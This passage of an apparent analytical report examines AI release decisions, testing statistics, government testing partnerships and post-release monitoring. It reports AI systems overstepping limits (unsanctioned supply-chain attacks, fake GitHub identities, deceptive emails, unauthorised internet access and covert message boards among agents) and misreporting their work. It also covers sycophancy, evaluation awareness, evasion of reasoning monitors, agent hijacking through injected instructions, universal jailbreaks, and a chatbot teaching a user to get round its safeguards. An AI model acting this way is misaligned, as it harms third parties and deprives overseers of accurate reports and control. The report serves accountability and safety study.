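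The board and the trust must give their own approval only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much of it. Requiring the extra approval makes sense, because this argument could justify almost any release in a reckless industry.

In both companies, the people who normally make the final decision also answer for the company's commercial success. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and oversees how staff carry it out. Anthropic does provide some checks. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The policy also provides for outside reviewers in some cases, who can comment on the report but not veto the decision.

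Few conditions in Anthropic's current policy would force it to stop. It promises to delay if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. METR counts Anthropic among the companies with halting conditions, but bases this on an older version of the policy, which Anthropic loosened in February 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. That is a fair point about candour, but the looser policy leaves the decision more to the judgement of Anthropic's executives.

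### Reading the system card

Outsiders can use the system card to trace the release decision back to the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts for threat models, the evaluations behind each High or Critical finding, and safeguards. Readers can check whether each danger in the threat models has a matching test, how hard the testers tried, and how many trials each percentage is based on.

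A card usually comes out with the model, too late for its readers to influence the decision to release it. Developers also correct cards after release. In the change log for the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI (2026) notes that it revised the model's HealthBench scores on September 22, 19 days after the release, because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction. Anyone who relies on a card's figures should note the date of the version they read.

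Anthropic's system cards accompany each new model, while its Risk Reports cover the company's overall risk, including the risk from some models it uses only internally. The difference matters for incidents like the Medicare breach, which involved an unreleased model. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly.

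### What a clean test result proves

If a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failures, the model may still fail, but too rarely to have shown up in the test.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, it is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, so the test is compatible with up to 300 failures in a million comparable conversations.

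The 0.03% failure rate is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true rate could be 300 failures per million conversations, 10 or none, and the test result is consistent with all three. Even a low limit allows for many failures in a popular product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one comparable conversation a week, a rate of 0.03% would mean 150,000 failures a week. A developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

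By the same formula, a model that never misbehaved in 300 test runs could still misbehave in as many as 1% of future runs. If it misbehaves once in *n* test runs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

Test prompts may not be independent, because testers often write a few hundred scenarios and have a program reword each one many times. A model that handles one version of a scenario safely will probably handle the others safely too, so the rewordings add little information. In the worst case, 10,000 prompts built from 100 scenarios are worth only 100 trials, and the ceiling is 3% rather than 0.03%. A system card that gives the number of prompts without the number of distinct scenarios can make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

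### Why real use differs from a test

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, but they usually aren't for the harms that matter most.

Length is one difference, because a conversation with 200 replies has 200 chances to go wrong. If the 0.03% ceiling applies to single replies and failures are independent, up to about 6% of such conversations would contain a failure. Failures probably aren't independent, because the model's input for each reply includes its earlier replies, which might amount to an hour of agreeing with the user. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra helps address this by including longer simulated conversations, but the results apply only to conversations of the kind and length that OpenAI simulated.

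A model can also have a high average score while failing distressed users. If one user in 1,000 is in crisis, a model that fails all of those users but answers everyone else perfectly would score 99.9% overall. Testing more users at random would barely change that score. The developer has to test the vulnerable group separately and report the result separately.

Attackers don't behave like a random sample either. If each attempt had a 0.03% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. A real attacker should do better, because they can learn from each refusal what to try next. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for known chemical and biological weapons, but says it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". For this kind of harm, the hours skilled people spent attacking the system and the access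 they had are more informative than the number of prompts.

A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, might follow the rules during tests and behave differently in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

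The finding weakens a clean result, although a model may write that a scenario looks artificial and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. If a model recognised the same share of 10,000 clean tests and a cautious reader discarded those, 5,890 would remain and the ceiling would rise from 0.03% to 0.05%. Even that ceiling holds only if the model took the remaining tests for real use. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and more tests of the same kind would not fix that problem.

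Developers can make tests more realistic. OpenAI tried to forecast Astra's misbehaviour by simulating its deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. A model should find it harder to identify tasks from real work as tests than invented ones. The method works for coding agents inside OpenAI, but it provides little evidence of how a model would respond to a lonely teenager late at night. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and it offers no guarantee about such models.

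### April 2025: OpenAI releases a sycophantic update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows that a model can pass its tests and still be unfit for release. The company rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account and is unusually frank about the company's mistake.

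The problem began in training. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several *reward signals* and making highly scored answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that the new signal and the other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

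OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Its automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process.

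Some of the expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they had not specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the same kind of rating had helped cause the problem in training. A model that had learned to please users would naturally score well on such ratings. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only one of the three checks that neither shared this flaw nor missed the behaviour entirely.

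By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. By then, users had spent several days with a fault that OpenAI's staff had partly sensed beforehand.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. This is a sensible change, but it gives more responsibility to the people who decide whether to launch, and they have no formula for how uneasy a tester must be before they cancel.

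### September 2026: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite decision. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex. On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the release after internal tests of *alignment*, the degree to which a model acts as people intend.

GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission and used external tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had or hadn't done, more often than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release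 over safety concerns*).

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect, because it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain said that a more persistent agent is more useful but may also persist when it should stop and ask. In 2025, OpenAI had given more weight to signs that users liked a model than to a worry about its behaviour. This time it gave more weight to the worry about behaviour, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o episode.

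OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch had a commercial cost. It came the day before the company's developer conference, and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to be careful. It was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Outsiders can't tell how much the decision was due to the test results and how much to the lawsuits. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will cancel a launch, but weaker evidence that it would do so without outside pressure.

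OpenAI also did not attribute the decision to a High or Critical threshold. Jain's stated reasons concern permission and honest reporting, which are not among the framework's three tracked categories. In both cases, people at OpenAI made a judgement that the published thresholds did not settle. That discretion let them release a model in 2025 that had passed its tests, and hold one back in 2026 for a fault that no threshold covered. Removing all discretion would have made it harder to hold back the second model.

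Outsiders can't see what standard a model must meet to be released. On November 17, 50 days after the report about GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In the passages of the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning. It was less resistant to jailbreaks too, so OpenAI adjusted its refusals.

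OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of its inaccurate reporting. GPT-6.2 may have been far better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and only slightly worse than GPT-6, in which case releasing it was consistent with the earlier decision. Or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that was close to the one it had rejected in September. To tell which, a reader would need both models' scores on the same tests and the score OpenAI considers good enough, and Jain's published remarks include neither.

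## Testing partnerships with governments

Most outsiders can examine a model only after its release. Government testers sometimes get access earlier, with some safeguards removed and internal documents to guide them. When a developer responds to a harm by citing a partnership with these testers, the value of that response depends on what the testers looked for, what they found and what the developer did about it.

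In the United States, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, does this work. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24.

### How an agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the first US agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, which then had a different name. By the end of that year, the American and British institutes had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to UK AISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

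Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the testing partnerships on May 5, 2026. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST attributes the renegotiation of earlier agreements to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not list the terms that changed. According to NIST, CAISI can test models before and after public release and do joint research with developers. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings.

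Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the companies described their contributions quite differently. Google DeepMind promised access to its "proprietary models" and data. Microsoft promised to build shared datasets and testing procedures with CAISI, but did not specify which models it would cover. xAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. An agreement with CAISI can therefore involve different commitments from different companies.

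The fullest public list of what testers receive comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes the company's work with the British institute on biological misuse. OpenAI supplied:

- prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released;
- "helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed;
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for safety; and
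- the option of switching off individual protections, to test the others separately.

It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. An ordinary attacker would have none of this access. The access lets testers find weaknesses faster, but some of the failures they find with it would be much harder for a real attacker to reproduce.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. Repeated testing suits safeguards better than a single test just before launch because each fix gets tested too.

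The developer sees the findings first. In the United States, government experts also discuss them in the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The public learns only what the agency or the company chooses to publish.

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can delay a release under these arrangements. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements" and lists no power to hold a model back. The EU has binding powers to evaluate models, but CAISI and UK AISI need the developer's consent to see anything unreleased. If they find a serious flaw, they can report it, argue for a repair and perhaps publish their findings, but the developer decides whether to delay the release.

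NIST says that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remain unreleased. This shows that the programme is active and that CAISI has access to some models before release. But NIST's announcement doesn't break the evaluations down by model or make clear how many took place before release. It also omits the most important figure here, the number of evaluations that led a developer to change or postpone a release.

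### What the tests have found

The best-documented American finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then red-teamed the released version and found two new security vulnerabilities. At first, these seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

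The flaws were serious, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. CAISI was able to find them because it had expertise in both AI and conventional hacking. But it seems to have found them after the product had reached the public, so early access did not keep them out of the release. These details come from OpenAI. NIST has confirmed that CAISI's research led to "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the specifics.

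UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports about its biological safeguards. In response, OpenAI fixed faults in the product, corrected its policy enforcement, and retrained some classifiers. Some of the faults came from how OpenAI had configured the product, and they let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would have missed them. OpenAI says that by the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across many harmful requests. It also says that UK AISI set off so many warnings in the process that a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

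Anthropic made a larger change after government testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that the company restructured its whole safeguard system instead of patching it, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. The redesign is good evidence that a partnership can change a product, but it doesn't rule out new jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

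UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra and reported on September 28, 2026, that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, which tamper with software that the real target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the exercise. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

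OpenAI's own test with a forbidden shortcut had the opposite result, with Sol often attacking the shortcut and Astra never doing so. The tests differ, so both results can be right. Part of the increase may also reflect skill rather than a greater willingness to break rules, if Astra completes attacks that Sol would have started and abandoned. Still, someone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to behave better than Sol in the British test. UK AISI's result supports OpenAI's caution that Astra's clean result did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

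The public learned of the British finding 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra to customers on September 3, though OpenAI may have known sooner. A software company deciding in early September whether to give Astra access to its code could not have used the result.

### When the test itself does harm

On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The agents being tested had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails.

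The task was a hacking exercise inside simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. But UK AISI had given the agents live internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The institute accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", CyberScoop reports, and points out that the public does not get models under these conditions.

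Features such as missing safeguards and realistic conditions make government testing informative but also dangerous. The UK AISI incident was the same kind of failure as the Medicare breach, in a government institute instead of a company. UK AISI itself disclosed the incident, and on October 1 it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A developer that responds to an agent's escape by proposing more government testing should also explain how the testers will contain the agents they test.

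### Which harms the tests address

CAISI concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks". Rozen and Godoy list cyber attacks on American infrastructure, help with chemical or biological weapons, and corruption of the data used to train American models. Testing partnerships are a relevant response to harms of that kind. They are also relevant to the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, because UK AISI studies agents that exceed their instructions. In March 2026 it published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of isolated test environments, and in July it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that developers use to watch their models.

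OpenAI would have learned little about the Wan case from this testing, because a model can pass every test of weapons knowledge and still agree too readily with a patient. The testing would also reveal little about how a chatbot responds to a teenager who talks about self-harm. A government test of the model would not have covered OpenAI's decision not to call the police in the Tumbler Ridge case.

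Sexual imagery is also outside CAISI's stated focus. xAI has agreed to government testing, but the agreement concerns national security, so it would not address a complaint about sexual images made with Grok.

UK AISI's interests are broader. In December 2025 it set out its approach to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and in April 2026 it published research showing that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is. Its partnership with Microsoft includes research on how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive contexts, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. This work could eventually produce good tests for cases like Wan's, but so far it is mostly research on how models behave in general, not an examination that a particular product must pass before people use it.

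A simple check is to ask which government test the model would have failed if it had shown the harmful behaviour. A developer can name one for help with a biological weapon, but for self-harm it would have to point to its own tests or commission new ones from experts such as clinicians who treat suicidal patients.

### The June 2026 order

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the government asks developers for early access to their most capable models, but only those that cross a threshold for cyber capabilities. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit "covered frontier models". As part of the classified process, the director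 of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as covered.

The access lasts for up to 30 days, counted back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model before everyone else. News reports usually count back from the release date instead. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer could offer three days or none. An earlier, unsigned draft set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

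A month may be enough to measure what a model can do, but it is a short time for improving safeguards, since UK AISI and OpenAI spent about three months on safeguards against biological misuse alone.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but says it builds "significant institutional architecture". An agency that classifies models, holds them for a month and helps select the first customers has considerable influence over a launch, even without formal power to forbid it.

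### The framework nobody published

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. On August 4 it discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but declined to publish it. Outsiders know about it only from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk. According to a person familiar with the briefing, neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model. Developers would submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible, and the government would keep them in a high-security environment and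 log all access.

Testing a nearly finished model has the advantage that the results apply to what customers will use. But it leaves little time for repairs, and it comes too late for incidents during development, such as the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack. The framework would reportedly limit the access of the company's own employees to the model during the month of review, but it would have no role in the months of development before that.

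The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. This saves smaller developers some work, though some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also leaves a gap in protection, since nobody can recall published weights. Governments can examine open-weight models without an agreement, as CAISI and UK AISI did when they jointly assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, but only after the weights are public.

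Three separate arrangements now exist, and a company's statement may not make clear which one it means:

| | CAISI agreements | UK AISI partnerships | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | National security | National security, misbehaving agents, some research on social harms | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Timing | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
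| Power to block a release | None announced | None announced | The order authorises none |
| What the public can read | Announcements and selected findings | Summaries, reports and selected findings | The order, but not the framework |

The White House accord of September 2026 is a fourth, separate promise, and concerns companies' internal controls and outside auditors.

### The case for secrecy and the lawsuit

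There are good reasons for some secrecy in this work. Publishing a flaw like the ones in ChatGPT Agent before it was fixed would help attackers. If the NSA published its cyber benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government would learn which skills worry the United States most. Companies would also share less if their competitors might see it. OpenAI would have been very unlikely to give UK AISI its prototypes and its monitors' reasoning under those conditions.

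These arguments apply to flaws, benchmarks and trade secrets, but they are much weaker for the rules of the review itself. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, wants to see those rules. On August 7 it asked four federal bodies for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which AI companies help find and repair software vulnerabilities.

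Protect Democracy sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. By then no agency had produced a document, according to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

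Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the group does not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also quotes an unnamed White House official, who told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. That remark expresses a preference without explaining why disclosure would do damage. The administration could make a reasonable argument for withholding the list of trusted partners, because publishing it would show thieves where to find unreleased models. It is hard to think of a similar argument for withholding the programme's legal basis.

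The complaint contrasts this with the Hugging Face attack. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent organisations had published detailed accounts of what went wrong, which other developers could use. But people working on the problem could not find out whether the government's review tests for it. Similarly, Congress cannot judge whether the programme works if it has not seen the terms.

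Protect Democracy is a party to the dispute, and its account of the framework relies heavily on press reports. But people on opposing sides of the debate over regulation also criticize the framework. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules: "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to the burden on companies, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Publishing the framework would help settle which of them is closer to the truth.

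### Why review is not accountability

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) usefully distinguishes review from accountability. In a review, government and industry exchange information and learn about risks. Accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation, and some way of assessing whether a company keeps its commitments. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it has an interest in recommending more of them, but the distinction is valid whether or not one accepts that recommendation.

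The ChatGPT Agent review was successful because CAISI found a problem and OpenAI fixed it. But if OpenAI had decided to delay the fix, CAISI would have had no announced way under its agreement to require it. UK AISI's Astra result came a little closer to accountability because outsiders could compare OpenAI's claims about the model with another organization's evidence. However, there was no published standard for judging whether 29.2% was acceptable, and OpenAI had already released the model.

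Developers can narrow this gap on their own by disclosing the version they submitted, the date, the safeguards they removed, the harms the agency tested for, the findings, and the changes they made in response. OpenAI's 2025 account includes much of this information, which a general statement such as "We work closely with governments on safety" leaves out.

### How voluntary is the cooperation?

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply and led to a worldwide suspension of access, according to Protect Democracy. The bureau relied on its export-control powers, which govern what may go to foreign countries and people. It had never before used them to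 control access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a group of undisclosed trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

Concerns about the models' cyber attack capabilities led to the action, according to BBB National Programs. If the danger was serious, the government's ability to act within hours is valuable, and no testing agreement had provided it. But the bureau published no threshold that the models had crossed, so outsiders can't tell whether its response was proportionate to a real danger, or whether another developer with a similar model would have received the same order.

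The June order does not contradict the directive. Under its terms, the section on frontier models creates no licensing power, and every agency keeps its existing legal authority. A developer may therefore be free to refuse the review and still face the export controls. Anthropic faced them even though it had been cooperating with CAISI since 2024.

Anthropic had also faced the government in court that spring over a federal ban on its technology. In March a judge paused the ban, writing that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" and calling them illegal retaliation under the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. The ban and the export controls were separate disputes, but together they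 give any developer a reason, unrelated to the usefulness of the testing, to stay on good terms with the administration.

This pressure can make a voluntary arrangement more effective, since companies are less likely to withdraw. It also makes their participation weaker evidence of their commitment to safety, and it may discourage them from objecting to a bad request. In late June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI limited access to its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. The government had requested this but had issued no public order.

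## Monitoring use and responding after a harm

A developer has to notice and respond to harms after release, however well its model does in testing. A full response has eight steps, but in press statements developers usually focus on the correction.

| Step | What a credible response discloses | What a press statement usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the harm | What raised the alarm, and when | Earlier warnings that staff missed or dismissed |
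| Review it | Who looked at it, how quickly, and under what rule | Disagreement among the reviewers |
| Restrict the account or feature | What the company blocked, for whom, and from what date | Known ways round the restriction |
| Notify victims or authorities | Whom it told, and how long after discovery | Anyone it has not yet told |
| Find the cause | How the failure happened, with evidence | The company's own decisions that contributed |
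| Correct it | The exact change and the products it covers | Users and products it does not cover |
| Retest | Failure rates before and after, on the same test | Any failure rate at all |
| Publish what happened | A dated account, with updates and open questions | Who outside the company checked it |

The steps need not happen in this order. A company may have to switch off a feature before anyone understands the fault, and it should warn victims early if they can still limit the damage. It may have good reasons to withhold some details, such as a user's private messages or a flaw that nobody has fixed, but it can still say what kind of information it left out.

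Restrictions can make monitoring harder. When a company bans a user who seems dangerous, it stops seeing what that person writes, unless it notices that they have opened another account.

### Why most flags are false

Automated monitoring has to find a few dangerous conversations among a huge number of harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million conversations reveal a real threat of violence, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

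| | Real threats | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 99,899,001 |

The share of flags that are real is:

threats caught ÷ (threats caught + false alarms) = 900 ÷ 100,899 ≈ 0.9%

About 111 of every 112 flags are therefore false, even though the classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless conversations. This is called the *base-rate problem*. When a test is used to detect something very rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

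Catching more threats would barely raise the share of flags that are real. A classifier that found all 1,000 threats would still raise about 100,000 false alarms, so under 1% of its flags would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% instead would raise the share to about 8%. A company that reports only the percentage of threats it catches therefore leaves out the false-alarm rate, which largely determines its reviewers' workload.

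At five minutes each, reading all 100,899 flags would take about 8,400 hours. If the 100 million conversations took place in one day, the company would need roughly 1,050 people working eight-hour shifts to keep up.

Human review removes many false alarms, but not enough to make referral to the police straightforward. Suppose reviewers refer 90% of the real threats they see and only 1% of the false alarms. They would report 810 real threats and about 1,000 innocent people to the police. More than half of the referrals would be wrong, and 190 of the original 1,000 threats would go unreported. Looking at a user's whole account should help, because someone planning an attack may trigger several flags. But a crime novelist may also trigger several, so a second flag on the same account is weaker evidence than it looks.

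In this example, employees would also read about 100,000 harmless conversations, some of them about illness, sex or family quarrels. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compares this with Google monitoring people's emails and reporting on them. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that making companies share information with police would increase existing concerns about surveillance. Both were responding to calls for a legal duty to report, but a company that voluntarily lowers its threshold exposes the same people to monitoring.

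These numbers are a good argument against sending every flag to the police. They are a much weaker argument against reporting an account once employees have read its messages and some of them think the threat is credible, because the company then has far more evidence than the original flag provided.

The 100 missed threats are the hardest part of the table to measure. Only about one in a million unflagged conversations is a missed threat, so a company that read 10,000 of these conversations at random would almost certainly find none. It could plant test conversations and count how many the classifier catches, but the result depends on how closely the tests resemble real threats. Otherwise, the company may learn of a miss only after someone has been hurt.

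A company could publish its totals for flags, human reviews and police referrals, and the share of referrals that police considered justified, without revealing anyone's messages. OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report would be a good place for these figures.

### What the companies knew

In January 2026, reports emerged that people were using Grok, the chatbot hosted on the social network X, to create and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Finding these images did not require a classifier, because users were sharing them. What X knew beforehand is less clear. Ofcom, the British media regulator, has used its formal powers to examine how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to remove.

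OpenAI had specific information about the Tumbler Ridge suspect, Jesse Van Rootselaar, eight months before the attack. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that the staff who reviewed the flagged account "did not identify credible and imminent planning". But Van Rootselaar had evaded OpenAI's ban by using a second account, which the company found only after police had named the shooter, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

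Outsiders have had little chance to judge OpenAI's decision not to call the police. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, according to a report on the province's lawsuit against the company (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist obtained some of the conversations and found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. If that is right, the model also failed, and OpenAI's explanation for not calling the police would not have revealed that failure.

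Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had several warnings, but different teams held them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

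OpenAI's security team opened an incident on July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of that response did not realise the message board existed. The team closed a security hole and rebuilt the affected system without finding out what the agents were using it for, and the evaluations resumed. By July 8 the agents had set up a new message board.

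### When they acted

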